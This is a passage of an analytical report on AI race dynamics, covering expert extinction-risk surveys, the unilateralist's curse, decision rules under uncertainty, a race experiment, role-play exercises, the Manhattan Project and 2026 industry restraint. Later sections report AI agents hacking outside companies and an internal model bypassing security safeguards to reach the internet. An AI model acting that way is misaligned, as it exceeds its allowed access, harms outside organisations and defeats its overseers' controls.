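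Only about 10% of the researchers invited to the latest survey replied, and its authors think it underrepresents people at the leading AI companies. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined to take part in the 2023 round because he thought many questions assumed a doomer's perspective. If others declined for the same reason, the results overstate the field's concern. AI Impacts' *FAQ* attributes the survey's poor reputation among some critics to misunderstandings.

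Question wording also has large effects. In the latest survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042, but a 50% chance that all occupations could be automated only by 2098. In 2023, the median estimate rose from 5% to 10% when the question covered only disasters caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, even though a narrower event cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that no expert has a track record of predicting AGI, so we cannot check whose estimates deserve more weight.

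Forecasters with good records on other subjects tend to give lower figures. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* cites a Forecasting Research Institute tournament in which the experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI this century was near 3%. The median among superforecasters, who were chosen for their past accuracy, was below 0.4%.

Individual estimates made headlines in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the company and OpenAI of recklessness. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, then put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. He was speaking for himself, not the company, and he called the risk from present models low, according to the Financial Express' *‘AI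 could kill all humans’*. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% was not an unreasonable estimate, but also said "Nobody knows how to estimate it", as quoted in the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Others gave no number. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

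Some researchers reject attempts to put a number on the risk. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. That is a fair criticism of anyone who presents a 10% risk estimate as a measurement. But nobody can test an estimate of 0.1% either, and a developer that goes ahead is acting as if the risk were low enough to accept.

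### The number that the surveys leave out

A developer deciding whether to race needs to know how much risk racing would add, but almost no survey includes that question. Suppose one researcher thinks the risk is 10% however fast anyone goes. Another thinks it is 15% with a race and 5% without one, and that a race is as likely as not. Asked for the overall risk, both would answer 10%. But if the first is right, A should join a determined rival's race however bad a disaster would be. If the second is right, then with the main example's figures, A should race only if *L* is below about 1.7.

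A commenter on Hanania's essay points out that forecasters may give low estimates of the risk because they expect regulation to prevent a disaster, so their optimism is not an argument against regulating. For the same reason, it is not an argument for racing. Williams's 70% estimate at least specifies a world without a slowdown, but we would also need his estimate for a world with one to calculate how much difference a slowdown would make.

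*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a late 2025 survey of 272 experts that used the Delphi method, in which experts revise their answers after seeing one another's reasoning. They judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030 if current trends continued. With reasonable and cost-effective precautions, the number fell to five, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). This supports the view that precautions matter, but the experts were not comparing fast development with slow. Their definition of catastrophe also included any financial loss above $100 billion, which is far short of an irreversible disaster, and the categories overlap too much to add up the figures.

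AI Impacts asked researchers which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. Portfolio reports that 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. The field is therefore evenly divided on whether more speed would be good or bad overall. But optimism covers the benefits of AI as well as its dangers, so someone could prefer a faster pace while believing that it adds risk.

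### How disagreement selects the racers

When each developer acts on its own estimate, the most optimistic ones race. Suppose the true risk is 12%, and racing is worthwhile only if the risk is below 10%. The developers' estimates are correct on average, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, so about two-thirds of them fall between 8% and 16%.

If the estimates follow a normal distribution, a single developer has about a 31% chance of estimating the risk below 10% and racing by mistake. Five independent developers all hold back only if all five estimates are above 10%, which has a probability of 0.69⁵, or about 16%. At least one developer therefore races with a probability of about 84%. Those that race estimate the risk at 7.4% on average. They may have been honest and careful but underestimated the risk by chance.

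If one developer estimates that the risk is low and starts racing, racing can become the best response for the others too, even if they think the risk is higher.

In a 2016 paper, the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any member of a group can take an action that affects everyone and each decides on their own judgment, even if they all want what is best for the whole group. In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details soon become widely known.

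Bostrom and colleagues argue that people in this position should be less willing to act alone than their own judgment suggests. One way to do this is to pool their estimates. The average of our five developers' estimates would fall below the 10% cutoff only about 13% of the time. The developers could also use a stricter cutoff without talking to each other. If each raced only when its own estimate was below about 6%, the chance that anyone raced would fall to 31%, the same as for a single developer using the 10% cutoff. But if one of the five kept the 10% cutoff, the chance would rise to 49%.

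Real developers read the same research and hire from one another, so their errors are probably correlated. The next table shows what this would change.

| Errors of the five developers | At least one races | All five race | Their average is below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 84% | 0.3% | 13% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 65% | 6% | 26% |
| Identical | 31% | 31% | 31% |

When developers' errors are correlated, it is less likely that at least one of them races by mistake, but much more likely that all of them do. Pooling their estimates also helps less, because they have less to learn from each other. Agreement among experts is likewise weaker evidence when their errors are correlated. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 AI models to the researchers' survey question. The models' agreement with the latest human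 median adds very little evidence, since they learned from much of the same text, which probably included earlier survey results.

The example also assumes that all developers apply the same cutoff. If they don't, the race also selects for developers with the most to gain from winning or the least to lose from disaster. People who consider the risk high can still work for a company that races, as Hubinger's estimate illustrates.

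### Choosing when the probability is in doubt

Suppose a developer consults three forecasters whom it trusts equally, and they put the risk at 1%, 10% and 25%. If one of them is correct and the developer has no idea which, it can use the ordinary average, 12%, because expected payoff falls linearly as the probability rises. The median is 10%, and averaging the odds geometrically, another common method, gives 6.7%. If the cutoff were 11%, the developer would build using either of these figures but not using the ordinary average. By the break-even formula, the median in the latest AI Impacts survey would justify building for any *L* up to 9, while the mean would justify it only up to about 4.5.

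When a rival is racing, the developer should average experts' estimates of how much racing would add to the risk. Suppose one expert thinks racing would raise the risk from 2% to 3%, another from 5% to 25%, and a third from 90% to 91%. The average total risk in a race is then about 40%, mainly because of the third expert. But the average added risk is about 7 points, and nearly all of it comes from the second expert, who thinks care makes a large difference. Extreme pessimism is therefore a strong reason never to build the system, but a much weaker reason to stay out of a race already under way.

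Averaging requires some idea of how much to trust each estimate. Under deep uncertainty, people cannot agree on that or on which model to use, and many would prefer a more cautious rule. The simplest, called maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin doesn't help A choose when a rival will race regardless, because disaster is possible whatever A does. A more useful rule, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler formalized in 1989, is to judge each option by its lowest expected payoff across the probabilities the player takes seriously.

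In the main example against a determined rival, with *L* = 2, going slowly is worth 0.124 to A. Suppose A thinks racing could add anywhere from 0 to 15 percentage points of risk. Racing is worth 0.145 to A at the midpoint of that range and −0.05 at the top. A developer that averages over the range should therefore race, while a cautious one that plans for the worst case should go slowly.

The cautious rule doesn't always favour restraint. In the earlier example of a careful developer, A's racing raised the total risk from 17% to 17.5%, because B's system carried a 20% risk. If A thinks the risk from B's system could be as high as 50%, the worst-case total risk is 41% if A goes slowly and 32.5% if it races, so the same rule favours racing. Anyone who recommends planning for the worst therefore has to say which worst case they mean, and governments that distrust each other will naturally think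 first of the one involving their rival.

A familiar objection to this kind of reasoning is that tiny probabilities of huge losses can outweigh every other consideration. In Bostrom's story "Pascal's Mugging", a stranger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with an astronomically larger reward. Pascal thinks the promise is almost certainly false, but the reward is so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Similarly, if *L* is a trillion because all future generations count, a one-in-a-billion risk of disaster is enough to rule out building the system. But the same reasoning could require racing if there were a one-in-a-billion chance that a rival would set up an everlasting tyranny.

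The usual reply is that most of the risks discussed here are not tiny. At the tournament experts' 3%, building is worse than never building once *L* is above about 32, which doesn't require astronomical stakes. Even the superforecasters' figure, a few in a thousand, is far above the risk people accept when they fly.

This reply is convincing for the decision to build, but less so for the decision to join a race, since one more racer might add only a small part of the total risk. Still, an extra tenth of a percentage point of extinction risk amounts to about eight million expected deaths among people now alive, without counting future generations.

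### Motivated belief

In the selection example, errors were equally likely in either direction. But a company whose value depends on building powerful AI has an incentive to believe that the risk is low, or at least lower if it builds the AI itself. If this incentive lowered every estimate by just two percentage points, the chance that a given developer races would rise from 31% to 50%, and the chance that at least one of five does would rise from 84% to 97%.

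Experiments on bargaining suggest that such a bias doesn't require dishonesty. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues had pairs of people negotiate over the same accident case. 28% of the pairs failed to settle when they learned which side they were on before reading the evidence, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. If people who assess AI risk behave similarly, it would help to have outsiders examine the evidence before they acquire a stake in the answer.

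But the bias may not always be towards optimism. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, the people at the AGI conferences, who were committed to pursuing general AI, gave the highest probability of catastrophe. Coxon says that people at the companies are more frightened in private than they admit in public. Researchers who are paid to study AI risk may be tempted to overstate it. These are good reasons to look at the arguments behind an estimate, but we can't tell from someone's motive how much to correct their estimate.

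### What waiting for evidence is worth

A state that waits to learn more about the risk, as in the earlier example of testing a system before deploying it, gains more when the estimates are further apart. Suppose *L* = 9 and the average risk is 10%, so building now is worth 0. If the true risk is equally likely to be 9% or 11%, waiting to find out and building only if it is 9% is worth 0.05. If it is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, waiting and building only if it is 1% is worth 0.45. Wide disagreement among experts is therefore a reason to wait, as long as evidence that could settle it is likely to arrive and the delay isn't too harmful.

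Some evidence about the risk is arriving. According to the Los Angeles Times, about 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company in the summer of 2026, long after researchers had answered the latest AI Impacts survey. It is less clear what such incidents show about much more capable systems. Hubinger says researchers don't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, and tests of present models may not settle whether a plan will work.

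Believing that the risk is high can also make people less willing to wait. In Growiec and Prettner's model of AI and economic growth, this happens because people give less weight to later benefits they may not survive to enjoy. For instance, someone who discounts the future by 2% a year values a benefit ten years away at about 82% of what it would be worth today. If they also expect a 5% chance of disaster each year, that falls to about 49%.

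The effect can reverse the choice between fast and slow development. In the earlier example with *L* = 0, five years of work cut the risk from 10% to 2%, and slow development was better if at least 91.8% of the value survived the delay. With a discount rate of 1%, about 95% survives, so A should wait. If there is also a 1% yearly chance that somebody else causes a disaster, which A's success would prevent, only about 90% survives, and A should go fast.

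This kind of impatience makes sense only if the danger is outside A's control. If A's own caution lowers the risk, a higher estimate is a reason to be more careful. Warning people that disaster is likely, without giving them reason to think restraint would make it less likely, could therefore make them less patient.

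## How people, governments and companies have acted in races

The racers in these models weigh added risk against the value of winning and make sensible guesses about what the other side will do. Nobody has watched a race to superintelligence from start to finish, so we can't check directly whether real racers behave this way. The closest evidence comes from a paid experiment, a series of role-playing exercises, the wartime race for the atomic bomb, and what AI companies and governments did in 2026.

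### A race for two pounds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of strangers race each other online, each playing a company. In every round, both players simultaneously chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them a step and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied got 50 each.

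Players received a flat £2 for about 20 minutes of their time, plus a bonus of £2 per hundred points, capped at £5.

Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. After each round, players saw both players' last choices, earnings, accumulated risk and progress. The researchers recruited 471 people and analysed the choices of 338, of whom 44% were South African.

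The next table shows how often players chose Unsafe from the second round on. The last column is our calculation for a nine-round game, the average length the rules imply. If both players always chose Safe, each would get 59 points.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Share of choices that were Unsafe | Expected points for each if both always chose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 61 |
| 60% | 56% | 27 |
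| 90% | 56% | 7 |

The stated risk made little difference. The researchers had planned to compare the 60% and 90% groups, and these differed by about 0.03 standard deviations, which is practically nothing. They added the 10% group later, and it chose Unsafe more often than the others by about a third of a standard deviation. (The caption of one chart gives the opposite direction, but the paper's other figures agree with the table.)

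One reason people chose Unsafe is that doing so occasionally can be advantageous at every level of risk. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe choice in nine rounds is enough to win outright. Even in the 90% group, that choice brings only a 10% chance of a setback, so it is worth about 99 points, compared with 59 for staying Safe. This explains why people sometimes chose Unsafe, but not why they did so more than half the time, even though choosing it constantly led to such poor results for both players.

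Attitude to risk doesn't explain who chose Unsafe either. Before the race, each player chose one of six coin-flip gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. People who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe. Each step towards the riskiest gamble was associated with about 2% lower odds of choosing it, a difference not statistically distinguishable from zero.

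The rival's last move mattered much more. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a player would choose it too were about 2.4 times as high, enough to turn a 50% chance into 70%. This may overstate the effect, because some pairs were more reckless than others throughout. The researchers had registered a statistical model in advance that allows for such differences. In that model, the odds that a player who had just chosen Safe would switch to Unsafe were only a third higher after the rival chose Unsafe, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

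The paper's title refers to a weaker finding. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step they were behind. This result is barely statistically significant, and only if the analysis accounts for how each player began the game. But in the same estimates, players who had just chosen Unsafe were slightly more likely to choose it again if they were ahead. Players also were not assigned to trail, and fell behind partly by choosing Safe more often than their rivals. Fernández Domingos and Han say that these analyses were exploratory and do not isolate a cause.

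A game played for £2 can show that people respond to reckless rivals by being reckless themselves, even when no nation, ideology or fortune is at stake. It also suggests that telling racers the risk is higher may not slow them down much. It can't show what a company's board would do if the company's survival were in question. The biggest difference from an AI race is that a player could escape the danger by losing, whereas a misaligned system would harm the losers too.

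### Races in a role-playing exercise

People with more knowledge of the subject have raced in longer games. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, an exercise about the development of advanced AI, between September 2020 and July 2024. They draw lessons from these sessions in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Most sessions had 8 to 12 players, divided into teams that represented governments and technology companies. Each turn, the teams chose their policies and research priorities without knowing the other teams' choices, and they could keep their own secret afterwards. A facilitator then decided the outcome.

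According to the facilitators, a race "generally" emerged between the companies, which stressed safety to governments but often gave it a lower priority internally. The teams often split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing side used military action to stop the winner from deploying its system. Good outcomes almost always required coordination. Players could agree to slow down, usually after a government stepped in, but they found it hard to trust each other and often cheated.

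The military attacks are what Katzke and Futerman expect from a state that sees its rival about to gain a decisive advantage. The teams often reached the most advanced AI at about the same time, which counts against the idea that one winner takes everything.

We can't turn "generally" into a rate, however, because the evidence is what three facilitators remembered, with written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions. They also helped to design the game and wrote the paper. During play, they had to decide how safe an advanced system turned out to be, so a disaster in the game partly reflects their own views about AI. They acknowledge these limitations.

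The players also differed from typical officials and executives. At least 39 sessions included people who worked on AI or its governance or were training to do so, and five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common. The designers built race-like conditions into the exercise, and players who had read that AI companies race would naturally play them that way. So the sessions are more useful for showing how agreements fail once a race has begun than for estimating how likely a race is.

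### The race against a German bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs, shows that a government can race for years against a rival that has largely stopped. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter telling President Roosevelt that fission might lead to extremely powerful bombs, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton, who directed the project's work in Chicago, warned that the Germans might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before American ones would be ready.

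In *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989), the historian Mark Walker shows that German army officials concluded early in 1942 that nuclear weapons could not be ready in time to affect the war, and handed the research over to civilians. German physicists kept working towards a reactor on a small scale but never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. The US Army set up a huge nuclear weapons programme in August 1942, a few months after the German army had decided against one.

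The record gives little support to the popular story that Germany's physicists stopped for moral reasons and kept the bomb from Hitler. In 1945, British intelligence secretly recorded ten captured German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house in England. Their shocked and confused first reactions to the news of Hiroshima suggest that they had not worked out how to build a bomb. The army's reasons for stopping were also practical: time and cost.

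The Allies learned only slowly that Germany had no atomic bomb. By early 1944, British intelligence doubted that Germany had a large programme, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the American programme, was unwilling to rely on an absence of evidence. In late November 1944, a scientific intelligence mission called Alsos found the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, wrote in his book *Alsos* (1947) that the papers convinced him that Germany had no bomb and was not close to one. In April 1945, Allied teams seized Germany's uranium and its last experimental reactor, which removed any remaining doubt.

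The Manhattan Project did not slow down. Joseph Rotblat left the Los Alamos laboratory at the end of 1944, but almost everyone else stayed. He explained in *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985) that he had joined only because he feared a German bomb. The first test took place ten weeks after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

Given what the Allies believed in 1942, racing was easy to defend. A Nazi monopoly on atomic bombs would have been an enormous loss, so even a modest chance that Germany was racing justified doing the same. It is more worrying that the programme continued after November 1944, when the original reason for racing had gone. The United States was still at war with Japan, and the programme was close to success. An AI race that began out of fear of China might likewise continue after news that China had stopped.

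The project also faced a small version of the gamble discussed in this report. At a meeting in Berkeley in the summer of 1942, Edward Teller asked whether a bomb could heat the air enough to start nitrogen fusion that would spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon found that it could not, because the hot air would lose energy by radiation faster than fusion could supply it. The main written analysis, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, dates from 1946, a year after the first test. It reaches the same conclusion but recommends further work, because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis.

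The often-repeated claim that the physicists accepted a three-in-a-million risk of igniting the atmosphere traces to a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck. She had interviewed Compton, who described that figure as the highest risk he would have tolerated. No known calculation produced it, and Bethe later insisted that ignition had been impossible, not just improbable. Compton's remark that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ignition comes from his 1956 memoir. He made both statements long after the event, so they are poor evidence of how the decision felt in 1942.

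The physicists could rule out igniting the atmosphere from what they knew about radiation and nuclear reactions. Nobody can rule out catastrophe from a misaligned superintelligence in this way, so an AI developer who cites this episode as a precedent needs a comparable calculation. Even good physicists made serious mistakes in such calculations. In 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test released about two and a half times the expected energy because its designers had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. In 1942, the people who checked the danger were also building the bomb, and nobody outside the project reviewed their work.

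### Restraint in the AI race of 2026

A company's restraint can be unilateral (it slows down regardless of what others do), conditional on what others do, or binding, if someone can enforce it. In 2026, AI companies and governments took several steps that people described as slowing the race, but none of these steps put a binding limit on speed.

| Step | Kind of restraint | Response |
|---|---|---|
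| Anthropic's new pause policy, February | Conditional on a large lead | None needed |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses after incidents, August and September | Unilateral, partial and temporary | No agreement to match them |
| Amodei's first essay, September | Evaluators unilateral, slower pace conditional | OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too |
| US–China talks, September | An agreement to talk | Neither side promised to slow |
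| White House accord, September | Voluntary, on safety controls | Six companies signed |
| Anthropic's training delay, November | Unilateral, length up to Anthropic | OpenAI called for common standards; Google had kept releasing models |

In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This makes commercial sense, since a company far ahead can pause without losing its lead. But the new policy lets Anthropic continue when a rival is close behind, which is when the leader in Armstrong's model is most likely to cut safety.

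The summer's pauses followed specific failures. OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Anthropic halted some of its testing and training for a time after its models broke into three outside organisations during tests. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the mood in mid-August to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, but added that AI companies had no formal agreement to do the same.

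OpenAI paused again in September. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that the company stopped training and evaluating most of its capable models after an internal model bypassed security safeguards to reach the internet. OpenAI says the pause set it back against competitors.

These pauses show that racing companies can stop quickly. They are weaker evidence that a company would give up its position to protect everyone else, because an AI that hacks other organisations exposes its maker to lawsuits, regulatory action and lost customers. A company that cared only about its own profits might therefore pause too. Slowing down before anything had gone wrong would be stronger evidence that a company was willing to put others' safety first.

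In September, people inside and outside the AI companies began to call for efforts to pace AI development. Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to do this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models."

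Amodei proposed three steps, and Anthropic took only the first on its own. That step was to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so they could check whether Anthropic followed its own safety rules. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and the third was to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his view that some forms of coordination would need government support, and that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He also wrote that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. So Amodei believes that speed adds a great deal of risk, but most of the slowdown he proposes depends on other companies and governments.

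Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded warmly to Dario Amodei's plan to slow AI development, but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed all of it. Altman said that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he then said research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

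Embedded evaluators could give rivals the early warning that pacing depends on. Musk's alternative, in which a company keeps its best models to itself, would work against this because competitors would know less about the company's progress. It may reduce misuse by customers, but the company's researchers could still use those models to build the next ones.

Governments were much less receptive to a slowdown. After Trump refused and Chinese state media reacted with hostility, Alberto concluded in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that a slowdown was not going to happen. Later in September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. These measures did not limit either country's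 AI development, but they could still be useful if the two governments are in a coordination game.

Four days after that announcement, six companies signed the White House accord: the chipmaker Nvidia and the AI developers Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. They promised to set up four layers of safety controls and audits, but they face no penalty for breaking the promise. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much from speeding up as it did before.

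Anthropic then slowed down without waiting for anyone else to do so. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the company postponed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. When a new model advances the frontier, the company will also wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable, though safety work is exempt. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay, so it is a better test of voluntary restraint than the summer's pauses.

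*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argues that the risk of disaster from building AI depends on what developers do, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. If the risk were fixed, waiting six weeks would achieve nothing.

How much Anthropic gave up is disputed. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By Gan's figures, a delay of that length would reduce a racing laboratory's expected payoff by about 4%, before counting the benefit of lower risk. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that smaller-scale research continued, which will make up for some of the lost time. But the company had also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees. These moves could affect its pace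 for longer than the delay.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is more sceptical, objecting that outsiders saw neither the original starting date nor any proof of the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. It also notes that Anthropic had disclosed the delay in October in its stock market listing documents, where it warned investors that safety measures could slow it down relative to competitors. Tech Trenches admits that this disclosure partly answers the objection, because a false statement in such a document carries legal risk. The delay was probably real, but a rival would still have trouble checking how long it lasted.

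The same article describes an earlier and perhaps larger sacrifice. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei later said that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. Holding back a finished model protects the public from misuse and gives rivals time to catch up, but it is a different kind of restraint because the developer can still train something more powerful.

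Anthropic's competitors do not seem to have slowed in response to its delay, though the evidence is thin. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's plan, notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google must have trained most of these before it could have known of the delay, so their release is not evidence of how it reacted. Anthropic released new versions of two models on 9 November. If Anthropic slowed a training run in November and a rival followed, neither decision would affect released products until months later.

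OpenAI's leaders published their own essay a few hours after Amodei's. They proposed common standards, so that careful companies would not lose out to faster ones, and a limit on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence, which would rise as safety methods improved. Amodei wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve its successors. Both companies are asking for rules that would also bind their competitors, which is what a laboratory in Gan's model would do.

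The Chinese edition of the same article, UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, reports critics' charge that Anthropic wants rules that protect it from smaller competitors. It also quotes Semafor's Reed Albergotti, who argues that a slowdown would suit the laboratories because each new model costs much more than the last. If he is right, companies could want to slow down together even if they didn't care about the risk. That would make an agreement easier to reach, but the pace that suited their finances might still be too fast for everyone else.

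Anthropic's shares rose by 16% on the day of the essay, but a stock index was adding the company at the same time, so the rise does not show that investors welcomed the delay. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips that new models require, disagreed that the industry needed to slow down.

The law may be a bigger obstacle to a slowdown than any of these interests. If rival companies agreed among themselves to develop more slowly, the authorities might treat them as a cartel. UA.News reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal.
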